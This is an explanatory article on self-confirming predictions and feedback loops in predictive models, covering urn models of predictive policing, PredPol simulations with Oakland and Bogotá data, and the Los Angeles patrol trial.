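# Self-confirming predictions: how algorithms produce the evidence that supports them

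## How a prediction can produce its own evidence

A self-confirming prediction leads people to act in ways that produce records supporting it, whether or not it was right when it was made. When a police department sends extra patrols to a neighborhood because a model predicts crime there, officers record more offenses there than they otherwise would have. When a bank charges a borrower more because a model rates them a bad risk, the payments become harder to meet and default becomes more likely. Anyone who later checks the prediction against the records will find a match that the prediction helped to cause.

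Social scientists have studied such effects for about a century, mostly in single public statements such as an economic forecast, an election poll, or a rumor about a bank. With predictive models, the process repeats. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes how organizations cope when a model's use changes its data. They retrain the model on the newest data, redeploy it, and repeat this indefinitely. This creates a feedback loop in which the model issues a prediction, someone acts on it, the action produces data, and the next version of the model learns from those data. Computer scientists study such loops under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues.

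A recorded outcome is whatever the system's data hold, such as an arrest, a repaid loan or a confirmed case of fraud, and it may differ from what actually happened. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish the property a decision-maker cares about, which often nobody can measure directly, from the measurements used in its place. Arrests are a poor measure of crime, for example, if police are much more likely to arrest members of some groups. Every data set has gaps between what is measured and what is true, but they become a different sort of problem when their size depends on the model's own earlier predictions.

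### Two groups and 200 inspections

A hypothetical benefits office has two groups of claimants, A and B, with 1,000 people in each. In each group, 10% of claimants (100 people) commit fraud, but nobody at the office knows this. Inspectors can check 200 files a round. They begin with 120 files drawn at random from group A and 80 from group B, a split based on something unrelated to fraud, such as an old habit. On average, they find 12 cases of fraud in A and 8 in B.

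The office now fits a model to its records, which list 2,000 claimants, 20 with a confirmed fraud and 1,980 without. Inspectors cleared 180 of the 1,980. Nobody opened the files of the other 1,800, but the data record all 1,980 claimants the same way. Recorded fraud per claimant is therefore 1.2% in group A and 0.8% in group B, and the model estimates group A's risk at 1.5 times group B's.

What happens next depends on how the office turns risk into inspections. Suppose it divides them in proportion to risk. Group A, with 1.5 times the risk, gets 1.5 times the inspections, again 120 against 80. The inspectors find 12 and 8 again, and retraining produces the same model. A model is called a stable point if retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. Had the office started at 70/30 or 90/10, it would also have stayed there in expectation, though real finds vary by chance, and an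 urn model describes how the split then wanders. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data that people see at such a point do not contradict the model, even where a better one exists.

An office short of inspectors has a reason to send more than a proportional share of them where the risk looks highest. Suppose it allots inspections by the square of the risk. The ratio of 1.5 becomes 2.25, so group A gets 2.25/3.25, or about 69%, of the inspections. The ratio in the next round of records then rises from 1.5 to 2.25, and the office squares that new ratio to allot the following round.

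| Round | Inspections, A and B | Cases found, A and B | Recorded risk of A relative to B | Weight on "group A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 and 80 | 12.0 and 8.0 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 138 and 62 | 13.8 and 6.2 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 167 and 33 | 16.7 and 3.3 | 5.06 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 192 and 8 | 19.2 and 0.8 | 25.6 | 3.24 |

The last column gives the weight of the feature "group A" in a model that adds up risk on a logarithmic scale, as many standard models roughly do. This weight is the natural logarithm of the risk ratio. Squaring a ratio doubles its logarithm, so the weight doubles with each retraining and is eight times its original value by the fourth round. An analyst who examined the model at that point would see group membership as an overwhelming predictor of fraud, even though the claimants have not changed.

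The exact numbers assume that the office retrains only on its latest round. If it pooled all its rounds, inspections of group A would still rise, but more slowly, from 120 to 138, 154 and 166. The power matters more, because any power above one widens the gap and any positive power below one narrows it. With square roots, for example, inspections of group A would fall from 120 to 110 and then 105.

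Because the fraud rates are equal, the office's 200 inspections yield 20 cases a round on average, however it divides them between the groups. Its overall success rate therefore never falls and gives nobody a reason to check for an error. Calculating cases per inspection for each group would expose the error. The rate is 12/120 in group A and 8/80 in group B, which is 10% in both, and it stays at 10% in every later round.

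That check takes little effort, but it works only because the inspectors draw files at random within each group. If they took the most suspicious files first, the two hit rates would partly reflect what share of each group's files they had inspected. The check also becomes less reliable with each round. By the fourth, group B receives about eight inspections, and eight random inspections at a true fraud rate of 10% find no fraud 43% of the time. An official who saw no cases in group B would be unlikely to conclude that the two groups have the same fraud rate.

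### Merton's bank and the four conditions

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the one-off version of this process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He illustrates it with a parable set in 1932 about the Last National Bank, which is flourishing and holds a large part of its resources in liquid form. One Wednesday, depositors who have heard a rumor that the bank is insolvent rush to withdraw their money. By the end of the next day, the withdrawals have made the bank insolvent.

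Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that provokes new behavior, which "makes the originally false conception come true". He called the result "a reign of error", since the prophet can cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the beginning. Merton thought this pattern occurred only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, for example, does not affect its orbit.

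Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, breaks the process into four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient.

- **Credibility.** Someone treats the prediction as fit to rely on. The reason need not be good evidence. People defer to an expert, follow the crowd, act out of fear, or simply take what the screen displays because the procedure was built around it.
- **Employment.** Someone uses the prediction. Depositors withdraw their savings; the office assigns its inspectors. Until then the prediction is inert.
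- **Employment sensitivity.** The system that the prediction concerns responds to this use. Banks do, and comets don't.
- **Realization.** The predicted outcome comes about, and it does so because of that response.

A bank run meets these conditions only through the combined actions of many depositors. No single withdrawal would make the bank fail, but each one gives the remaining depositors another reason to believe the rumor.

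The third condition makes the benefits office a more awkward case. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) distinguish two kinds of sensitivity, using the example of a teacher who expects a student to do well. The teacher may set harder exercises, from which the student learns more. This is substantive sensitivity, because the student's actual performance changes. Sensitivity is interpretive if the teacher just grades the student's essay more generously, since only the measure of success changes. King and Mertens classify predictive policing as interpretive when the crime rate is a count of arrests or reports, because people in the patrolled area may behave as before while officers notice more of what they do.

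*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) requires that the predicted thing really happen, and excludes cases in which the believer merely perceives that it has. By that definition, the benefits office has no self-fulfilling prophecy. The strictness has some merit, since the statement "claimants in group A commit more fraud" is still as false in round four as it was in round one. But the statement "the office will record more fraud in group A" comes true every time, and the office retrains its model on those records. A wider definition that includes such cases is therefore more useful for judging a predictive system. "Self-confirming" fits this definition better than "self-fulfilling" because it leaves open whether anything besides the record has changed.

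The other dispute is over whether the initial belief must be false. Merton required this, but King and Mertens do not. They call a prophecy transformative if it changes the outcome, as when a student succeeds only because of the prediction, and operative if it brings about a result that would have happened anyway by another path. They point out that a careless bonfire still causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started a similar one. They also give a practical reason for dropping the requirement. It is often easier to see that a prediction fulfilled itself than to say which kind it was, because the kind depends on what would have happened without the prediction. Mertens later went further, writing that it may be impossible to find out in retrospect.

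Biggs takes a middle position and calls the starting belief "false or arbitrary". If police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to know whether the crowd was peaceful before the attack. The expectation of violence still counts as self-confirming if police restraint would have led to a different outcome.

In the benefits office example, acting on an accurate prediction can make the next one wrong. Now suppose that group A really does have a fraud rate of 15%, against 10% in group B, and that the office begins with 100 inspections of each. It finds 15 cases in group A and 10 in group B, and the model correctly gives group A 1.5 times the risk. The office then divides its next 200 inspections in proportion, 120 to 80, and finds 18 cases and 8. The ratio of recorded fraud per claimant is now 2.25, and a round later it is about 3.4, although the true ratio is still 1.5.

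### Three routes into the data

A prediction can affect its own evidence by changing what someone observes, what happens, or what people see and choose. To show where these effects occur, Pagan and colleagues describe automated decision-making as a pipeline. A person enters the pool with certain characteristics, shows some of them as measurable features, and has an outcome. The features and outcomes become training data for a model, which makes a prediction, and someone makes a decision. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five feedback loops by the part of the pipeline that the decision alters.

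The benefits office's decisions determine which outcomes enter the training data, which Pagan and colleagues call an ML model feedback loop. The same thing happens when employers learn about the skills only of candidates they hired, or when lenders see repayment only from people who received a loan. A related loop, the sampling feedback loop, changes who enters the pool. If a speech recognition product serves non-native speakers badly, some stop using it, the company collects less of their speech, and later versions may serve them even worse.

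When a higher interest rate leads a borrower to default, the record of the default is accurate. If the lender uses that result again, for instance in retraining, this is an outcome feedback loop. Better record-keeping would fix the benefits office's problem, but it is not enough here, because the lender still wouldn't know whether the same borrower would have repaid at a lower rate. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a lender could address part of the problem by predicting default for a given interest rate, which includes the lender's own action in the model.

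Recommendations influence what people see and choose. A site predicts that a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently, and records the click. Two kinds of feedback loop can follow, and the click alone doesn't show which one occurred. In a feature feedback loop, the visitor's measured history changes because it includes time spent on a video the site offered, even if the visitor's tastes stay the same. In an individual feedback loop, the person changes, as when a steady supply of certain news articles shifts a reader's political opinion.

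One system can contain several feedback loops. Pagan and colleagues note that lending decisions can affect a person's creditworthiness, credit score and repayment, as well as the lender's training data and who applies next. It is therefore more useful to ask what each lending decision changes than to ask which loop a lender has.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

Acting on a prediction can also make it fail. Merton mentioned this "suicidal prophecy" only in a footnote. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert whose navigation system recommends a small country road as the fastest way home. So many of them follow the advice that the road jams and is no longer the fastest.

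People often make predictions in order to prevent the predicted outcome. Mertens gives the example of a person who tests positive for a BRCA gene mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, and has a double mastectomy. The test result is credible, the patient acts on it, and the risk responds to the action. Only the fourth condition fails, because the surgery is meant to lower the risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. When one predicts a high risk of readmission, the patient gets follow-up care that keeps them out of the hospital. A high predicted risk of death from the other may lead staff to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

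A prediction can appear to confirm or undermine itself depending on how the outcome is measured. King and Mertens consider a forecast of high crime that brings more patrols to an area. Crime there may rise if it is measured by arrests, which would support the forecast, but fall if it is measured independently of the patrols, because people move elsewhere or change their behavior.

Self-defeating predictions also leave misleading records. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) describes a shop that forecasts a shortage and restocks early. Sales stay flat, and the data look just like those for a product with steady demand. Likewise, when doctors stabilize a patient after a warning, the warning can look like a false alarm. A model retrained on such records can learn to treat the danger signs as harmless. If staff then relax their precautions, the danger returns.

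Economists long doubted that a public forecast could remain accurate once published. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can be correct even when its publication affects the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out the argument in modern notation. Let *R*(*p*) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the prediction *p*. The forecast comes true if *R*(*p*) = *p*. When outcomes lie within a fixed range and *R* is continuous, at least one prediction meets this condition.

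Suppose a road takes 40 minutes if the forecast is 20, because drivers flock to it, and 20 minutes if the forecast is 40, because they avoid it. If travel time changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast in between comes true; if the relationship is linear, that forecast is 30. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) extends this argument with modern tools and proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. In Merton's bank example, a trusted forecast that the bank will fail would prove accurate because it leads depositors to withdraw their money, even though a trusted forecast that it will survive would also prove accurate, because it keeps them calm.

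## Sending observers where incidents are predicted: the urn model

When the benefits office divided its inspections in proportion to recorded fraud, the 60/40 split stayed the same only on average. In one round, inspectors might find 14 cases in group A and 7 in group B, and the office would retrain on those numbers. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out where this kind of process leads in the long run. They modeled a police department that sends patrols where its records predict crime, using an urn, a device from probability theory in which each random draw can change what the urn holds.

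### One officer and two areas

A precinct has two areas, A and B, and one officer, who can patrol only one area a day. An urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, marked A or B for the area where it happened. Each morning someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer spends the day in the area marked on the ball. With 60 A balls and 40 B balls, the officer has a 60% chance of going to A. If the officer finds a crime, someone adds a ball with that area's letter to the urn. Otherwise, the urn stays the same.

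The department uses the share of A balls both to estimate A's share of crime and to allocate patrols, and each new ball works like a small retraining. Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, explains that Eggenberger and Pólya introduced this type of urn in 1923 as a simple model of contagious disease, in which each infected patient makes the next infection more likely. Similarly, each crime recorded in an area makes another record from that area more likely.

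In the model, the department keeps only a count of incidents. It doesn't record how many days the officer spent in each area, so nobody can calculate finds per visit, the check that would have exposed the benefits office's error. Officers find crime at the true rate. If area A has a crime rate of 10%, the officer finds crime on one visit in ten, however often the officer goes there and whoever lives there. This assumption favors the police, since it rules out prejudice and differences in how visible crime is. The model also assumes that patrols don't deter crime.

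Ensign and colleagues judge the outcome against a goal they call effective policing, which is that each area's share of the police should equal its share of the crime. They justify this goal by imagining a city with exactly enough officers to stop all its crime. Dividing the officers this way would give each area enough to stop its own crime.

### Equal crime rates

Suppose first that A and B have the same crime rate. If 60% of the balls in the urn are A balls, then on average 60% of the balls added are too, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall. The crime rate affects only how often balls are added. The share still settles eventually, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total than the last.

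If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, the chance that the first three finds all come from A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. The chance of two finds in A and then one in B is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The other two orders have the same probability, so the chance of exactly two finds in A is also 1/4. By symmetry, the chances of one and of none are 1/4 each, so all four totals are equally likely. The same pattern holds after any number of finds. In the long run, the share of patrols going to A is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

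With other starting counts, the long-run share is a random draw from a Beta distribution, a probability distribution on the range from 0 to 1. Its two parameters are the starting numbers of A balls and B balls, so it does not depend on the crime rate. Its mean is the starting share, and its spread shrinks as the starting counts grow.

Suppose the benefits office picked one file at a time by this method, starting with its 12 recorded cases in group A and 8 in group B. Group A's long-run share of inspections would average 60%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and group B would have an 18% chance of ending up with the majority. A longer history makes the result more predictable but no more accurate. With 609 and 379 starting balls, the counts that Ensign and colleagues later use for two areas of Oakland, the long-run share would average 62%, with a standard deviation of only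 1.5 points. If crime rates were equal, the correct share would be 50%, but the police department would almost certainly never reach it. An officer who chose the area each day by tossing a fair coin would find out that the rates were equal.

In *Bias in algorithms* (2022), the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reported a similar result from a simulation of two neighborhoods with equal crime rates. Patrols that began with a 20/80 split and followed recorded crime proportionally stayed at 20/80. When a simple machine learning model called naive Bayes directed the patrols instead, all of them ended up in the second neighborhood after about 40 weeks. Even from an equal split, the model eventually sent every patrol to one neighborhood. Over ten runs, the patrols ended up in each neighborhood five times. Some runs took 75 weeks, and one took more than 400. The model exaggerated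 chance differences in the records, much as the benefits office did when it squared its risk estimates.

### Rates of 10% and 11%

Now let area A have a crime rate of 10% and area B a rate of 11%. If the officer splits 200 days evenly, he finds crime 10 times in A and 11 times in B, so 52.4% of the new balls are B balls, which is B's true share of crime. But once 52.4% of patrols go to B, B has more visits as well as the higher rate, so it supplies 54.8% of the new balls. The share of new balls from B is always higher than the share already in the urn.

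Renlund's method describes this with a drift function, which gives the average push on the urn's share at each point. Let *x* be the share of A balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the two crime rates. The drift is then

*f*(*x*) = (λ_A − λ_B) *x*(1 − *x*).

The share can settle only where the drift is zero, which here is at 0 or 1. Between them, the drift is always toward the area with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the long-run share of patrols in B is 100%, although B has only 52.4% of the crime. The starting counts no longer affect the long-run share.

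They do affect the time it takes, which is extremely long when the rates are this close. If both counts grow at their expected pace, B's count rises as the 1.1th power of A's. Starting from 100 balls each, B would reach a 90% share only after the department had recorded about 350 billion incidents in A. For two areas this similar, the theorem is a much better guide to the direction of the error than to the shares a police department would actually see. The process is much faster when the rates differ more or when the department stops using old records.

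It is also debatable whether sending every patrol to B is a mistake. Renlund's interest in these urns came from models of learning, in which a draw is an action and a new ball is its reward. If the department wanted only to find as many crimes as possible, and each extra visit to B remained as productive as the last, sending every patrol there would be the best policy. Anyone who thinks people in A should get protection in proportion to the crime they suffer would consider it a bad policy. An estimate based on the records would also be wrong, because it would place nearly all the crime in B.

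### Adding reports from residents

Police also hear about crimes from victims and witnesses. Ensign and colleagues call these "reported" incidents, and call those that officers find on patrol "discovered" incidents. Reports come in from both areas every day, wherever the officer is. In the model, the two sources have weights that add up to one, and both follow the true crime rate.

Two areas of Oakland have estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and this example gives reports and discoveries equal weight. Because these rates are daily counts, the model can add several balls to the urn in a day, and fractional numbers of balls are averages.

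| Where the officer goes | New A balls | New B balls |
|---|---|---|
| Area A | 3.69 | 1.41 |
| Area B | 1.845 | 2.82 |

On a day in A, half of A's 3.69 balls come from discoveries and half from reports. Area B contributes only reports, at half weight, which makes 1.41. If the officer spends a share *x* of days in A, the urn gains on average 1.845 + 1.845*x* A balls and 2.82 − 1.41*x* B balls a day. It settles when A's share of the new balls equals *x*, which gives the equation

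−0.435*x*² − 2.82*x* + 1.845 = 0.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.599. Area A therefore gets 59.9% of the patrols, whereas its true share of crime is 3.69/6.51, or 56.7%. (An approximation that Ensign and colleagues derive for the general case would give about 65% here.)

Repeating the calculation with other weights shows how much the reports help. The right-hand column pairs area A with a third Oakland area, whose estimated rate is 2.36.

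| Weight on reports | Patrols in A, other area's rate 2.82 | Patrols in A, other area's rate 2.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| 25% | 65.7% | 73.8% |
| 50% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| 100% (true share) | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Even a small weight on reports prevents the complete runaway, because an area that nobody patrols still generates records. When the two crime rates are equal, it also brings each area's long-run share of patrols to 50%, whatever the starting counts. For the areas with rates of 10% and 11%, equal weights would send 53.6% of patrols to B, close to the correct 52.4%.

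The error disappears completely only if the department ignores what its officers discover or if the areas have equal crime rates. Ensign and colleagues point out that predictions are most useful where crime rates differ, which is also where the feedback distorts them. They also suspect that their assumption about reports makes the results look better than they would be in practice.

### Simulations with Oakland data

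The Oakland rates come from earlier work by the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac. In *Quantifying Injustice*, Whitcher explains that they combined census data with a national survey to estimate where people used illegal drugs. Ensign and colleagues chose the area with the most recorded drug incidents, the area with the second most, and one picked at random. The police had recorded 609, 379 and 7 incidents in these areas, and those counts became the numbers of starting balls. The estimated daily rates were 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. The randomly chosen area had about 64% as much estimated drug use as the top area but only about 1% as many recorded incidents.

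The simulations compared the top area with each of the others, running the urn 1,000 times over 1,000 simulated days. Every ball also had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate a system that gives less weight to old data. When only discovered incidents were used to update the urns, they converged on sending all patrols to the top area. With an equal mix of discovered and reported incidents, they settled closer to the true shares but still did not match them.

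Forgetting speeds up the runaway in this model, even though it removes the biased history. If an urn loses 1% of its balls and gains three or four each day, its total levels off at a few hundred, so every new find moves the share more than it would in an urn holding thousands. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without forgetting, but the change should be slower. If the counts for the top two areas grow at their expected pace without forgetting, the top area's share rises from 62% to only about 70% in 1,000 days.

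The urn is a simplified version of PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other cities have used to choose where to patrol. PredPol's developers adapted a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a form that Ensign and colleagues give, the predicted crime rate in area *r* at time *t* is

λ_r(*t*) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*_i)),

where the sum covers all earlier recorded incidents in the area, at times *t*_i. The term μ_r is a constant background rate. Each incident raises the predicted rate by θω at once, and this increase then fades at a speed set by ω. Over time, the model expects each incident to trigger θ further ones. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, for example, an incident adds 0.02 crimes a day to the forecast, and half of that addition is gone after a week.

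The formula uses only the times and places of recorded incidents. This works well for earthquakes, because seismometers record them whether or not anyone predicted them, but discovered crimes enter PredPol's data only where an officer was present.

Ensign and colleagues then replaced the urn with an implementation of PredPol's published algorithm. On each simulated day, the program retrained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted rates for two areas. The officer went to each area with a probability proportional to its predicted rate. They simulated one year 300 times. The share of patrols fluctuated wildly from run to run, unlike the urn's steady movement toward 100%, and did not approach the true share. The program was still susceptible to runaway feedback when they added many reported incidents. These results support the claim that PredPol's algorithm can't recover the crime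 rates from such data more than they support any precise forecast of where patrols would end up.

A model with two areas and one officer is much simpler than a real city. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing across Baltimore's neighborhoods, using the city's crime records and either 40 or 400 officers. They compared PredPol with conventional hot spots policing, which they represented by smoothing past incidents into a map of crime density. Both methods produced feedback. In the setting they mapped, with 40 officers and a 40% chance that residents report a crime, patrols were more concentrated on the last day than on the first.

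PredPol detected the largest share of crime on average in seven of their eight settings, but its bias grew faster. By the last day, the density method using a full year of data was the most accurate in six of the eight. In some settings the feedback moved patrols toward White neighborhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland. The feedback amplifies whatever pattern the local records contain, so its direction in one city is poor evidence of its direction in another.

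### Discarding some of what officers find

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that changes only the model's input data. After the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball from the urn. The new incident goes into the records only if the second ball names the *other* area. The more often the officer patrols an area, the larger the share of its discovered incidents the department leaves out.

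Suppose an officer patrols A on 90% of days and B on 10%, and both areas have a crime rate of 10%. Over 1,000 days, the officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department keeps 10% of the incidents from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves 9 from each area, so the records correctly show equal crime.

With unequal rates, the average number of new A balls a day is *x* × λ_A × (1 − *x*), and the number of new B balls is (1 − *x*) × λ_B × *x*. Both contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so the new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates wherever the patrols currently go. The drift becomes

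*f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*)[λ_A(1 − *x*) − λ_B*x*].

With the correction, the expected change in A's share of the urn is zero when that share equals A's true share of crime, λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B). When the urn is above or below that value, it tends to move back toward it. In the simulations, the corrected urns converged on 56.7% and 61.0% for the two Oakland pairs. After the same filtering, PredPol's predictions varied around the right values but remained noisy.

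When the department also uses residents' reports, the discard rule applies only to discoveries, because patrols don't affect how many reports arrive. On a day when the officer patrols A, the data for A include both discoveries and reports, while the data for B include only reports, counted at half weight, which understates crime in B. Ensign and colleagues therefore count reports at full weight in the area the officer did not visit. With both changes, the simulated urns and PredPol again came close to the true shares.

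In the 90/10 example, the department corrects its data by discarding 82 of its 100 incidents, which is wasteful. Ensign and colleagues note that it could instead keep every incident and weight each one in inverse proportion to its chance of entering the sample. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson described this method in 1952 for surveys that are more likely to reach some people than others. An incident in A then has a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and an incident in B has a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. After weighting, the 90 incidents in A and the 10 in B each add up to 100.

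Weighting preserves the data, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on a few incidents in the area that officers rarely visit. In 37% of 100-day periods, the officer would find no crime in B, and the weighted estimate for B would be zero. In the rest, each incident found there would count as ten. Ensign and colleagues expect their solution to extend to more than two areas, but they warn of technical difficulties when the probabilities become much smaller. In a city with hundreds of areas, one incident might have to count as hundreds.

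Both versions also require that every area has some chance of a patrol and that the department knows what that chance is. Ensign and colleagues meet this requirement by choosing each day's patrol at random. A department that sends officers only to the top places on a ranked list gives everywhere else a probability of zero. It has no discovered incidents from those other places to reweight, so the correction cannot work unless the department adds exploration, meaning occasional patrols of lower-ranked places.

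### When the records do not track crime

The correction adjusts for how often officers visit an area, but not for how much of the crime there they notice. Suppose an officer's visit coincides with a crime 20% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B. Crime in A mostly happens on the street, and officers notice 60% of it. In B it happens indoors, and they notice 30%. Officers therefore find crime on 12% of visits to A and 9% of visits to B. Without the correction, all patrols eventually go to A, which has less crime. With it, A still gets 12/21, or 57%, of the patrols, though it has only 40% of the crime. In FRA's simulation, when residents reported nothing, every patrol could likewise end up in the neighborhood where crime was easier to see, even if there was less of it.

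The weights are also wrong if several officers patrol the same area. Semsar and colleagues assume that each officer in a neighborhood has a 50% chance of detecting a given crime, so one officer detects half the crimes and four detect about 94%. A department that divided the number of crimes detected by the number of officers would conclude that the area with four had less than half its actual crime. To correct the records, it would need to know how detection rises with patrols, but the urn model just assumes the two rise in proportion.

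A department could avoid all of these problems with discoveries by using only reports. PredPol's makers say their product does something close to this. According to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021), the company has stated that it uses neither arrest data nor records of drug offenses. That is a strong objection to treating the Oakland simulations as a description of the product in use, but it doesn't change the mathematics of discovered incidents. In the urn model, using only reports gives the right answer if people in every area report the same share of crimes.

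Akpinar and colleagues tested that condition with survey data from 19 districts of Bogotá, where residents had said whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had reported it to the police. Reporting rates ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. In Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims in the first half of 2014, and 13% of victims had reported it. In Kennedy, the figures were 13% and 28%. Per resident, Usaquén thus had 38% more victims than Kennedy but 36% fewer reports.

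They generated six years of artificial crime data to match the survey, trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes alone, and had it choose 50 hot spots a day from a grid of one-kilometer squares. On average, Usaquén received 20.4% as many hot spots as it should have, while Kennedy received 126.1%. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed on average 2.7 times as much crime as a square in Kennedy to become a hot spot. A simple moving average of past crime counts produced similar errors, so the problem was not specific to PredPol's type of model.

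The simulation has no feedback loop, since patrols do not add to the data. Its errors come entirely from differences in who calls the police. A department that escapes the loop by dropping the incidents its patrols discover would therefore replace an error that patrols reinforce with one caused by differences in reporting. Which error is larger depends on the city. FRA's simulation, which did include patrols, suggests when reporting matters most. Where reporting rates differed by more than a factor of two and crime rates were nearly equal, the neighborhood with less crime received most of the patrols.

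If the department knew each district's reporting rate, it could divide that district's predictions by the rate. Akpinar and colleagues tried this with the exact rates from their simulation. Most districts then received roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. Dividing by a district's rate raises the predictions for all its squares by the same factor, even those where victims happened to report most of the crime. Correcting each square would require its own reporting rate, which would take a representative survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

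## What police and welfare-fraud deployments show

The patrols in the urn model were simulated. To show the same loop in a real city, researchers would have to show that officers went where the model sent them, that their presence changed what the department recorded, and that those changes affected later predictions. The best-known studies each cover only some of these steps.

### Drug records in Oakland

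*To predict and serve?* (2016), the source of the Oakland rates in the urn simulations, estimated drug crime in the city without relying on police records. Lum and Isaac applied a 2011 national health survey to a synthetic population, a set of imaginary residents with the same demographic make-up as the real city. The estimated rate was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other parts of the city.

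They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police department's drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Had officers followed the predictions, they would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about equal across the groups.

This result involves no feedback, because the 2011 records were already complete and no officer acted on the predictions. It shows only that the algorithm reproduces the pattern in its input. Lum and Isaac tested the effect of feedback in a second run. Wherever PredPol sent patrols, they added 20% to the day's recorded crimes and included the extra crimes in the data for later predictions. The gap between predicted crime in targeted and untargeted places grew wider than in the first run. Lum and Isaac assumed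 the 20% figure. They thought it plausible that officers find more crime where they spend more time, but they did not measure how much more.

Lum and Isaac's simulation also makes a milder assumption than the basic urn model, in which an unpatrolled area produces no records. In the simulation, an unpatrolled square keeps its original records, and constant patrols raise a square's count by 20%. If predictions followed the counts, a square could stay on the patrol list until another square had over 20% more crime. A 20% increase is enough to lock in an early choice between similar squares, but not to make one area appear to have all the crime.

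### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analyzed arrests from a randomized trial that three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department ran between November 2011 and January 2013. The Markup (2021) describes the research as the work of PredPol's founders, so the researchers had an interest in the answer.

Each day, an algorithm and a human analyst separately produced a map of 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, and officers received one of the two maps at random. The officers did not know there were two kinds. The analysis covers 510 days across the three divisions. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for days with the analyst's map and the second is for days with the algorithm's.

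| Division | Arrests in the whole division | Arrests inside the boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes in the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,016 and 1,092 | 33 and 61 | 14.9 and 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 1,614 and 1,531 | 34 and 57 | 7.0 and 5.6 |
| Southwest | 2,840 and 2,702 | 102 and 208 | 10.3 and 10.7 |

The ethnic mix of arrests hardly differed between the two kinds of day. In Southwest, for example, Black people made up 66% of arrests under the analyst's maps and 67% under the algorithm's. (The counts include only Black, Latino and white people, and the North Hollywood figures adjust for an unequal number of days.)

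Arrests roughly doubled inside the boxes. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's accuracy, because it picked places with more crime and arrests per reported crime did not rise. That may well be right, but the ratio is a weak test for feedback. If some crimes were recorded only because an officer was there, they would raise both the crime count and the arrest count, and the ratio could stay the same.

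The reassuring result on ethnicity comes mostly from arrests that had little to do with the maps. On the algorithm's days, only 6% of arrests took place inside the boxes, so even a large change there would barely move the division's totals. In the Southwest boxes, the Black share of arrests was 70% under the analyst's maps (71 of 102) and 76% under the algorithm's (158 of 208). A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. The trial found no significant effect in the boxes, but with so few arrests there, it could easily have missed one.

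The Los Angeles trial is an even weaker test of a loop that builds over years, because its longest run lasted 239 days and its divisions switched between maps from day to day. Whatever patrols added to the records on one day became part of the history available for both maps later, so a growing distortion would affect both kinds of day and cancel out when they were compared. To detect it, a trial would have to keep whole divisions on one method for years and keep their data separate.

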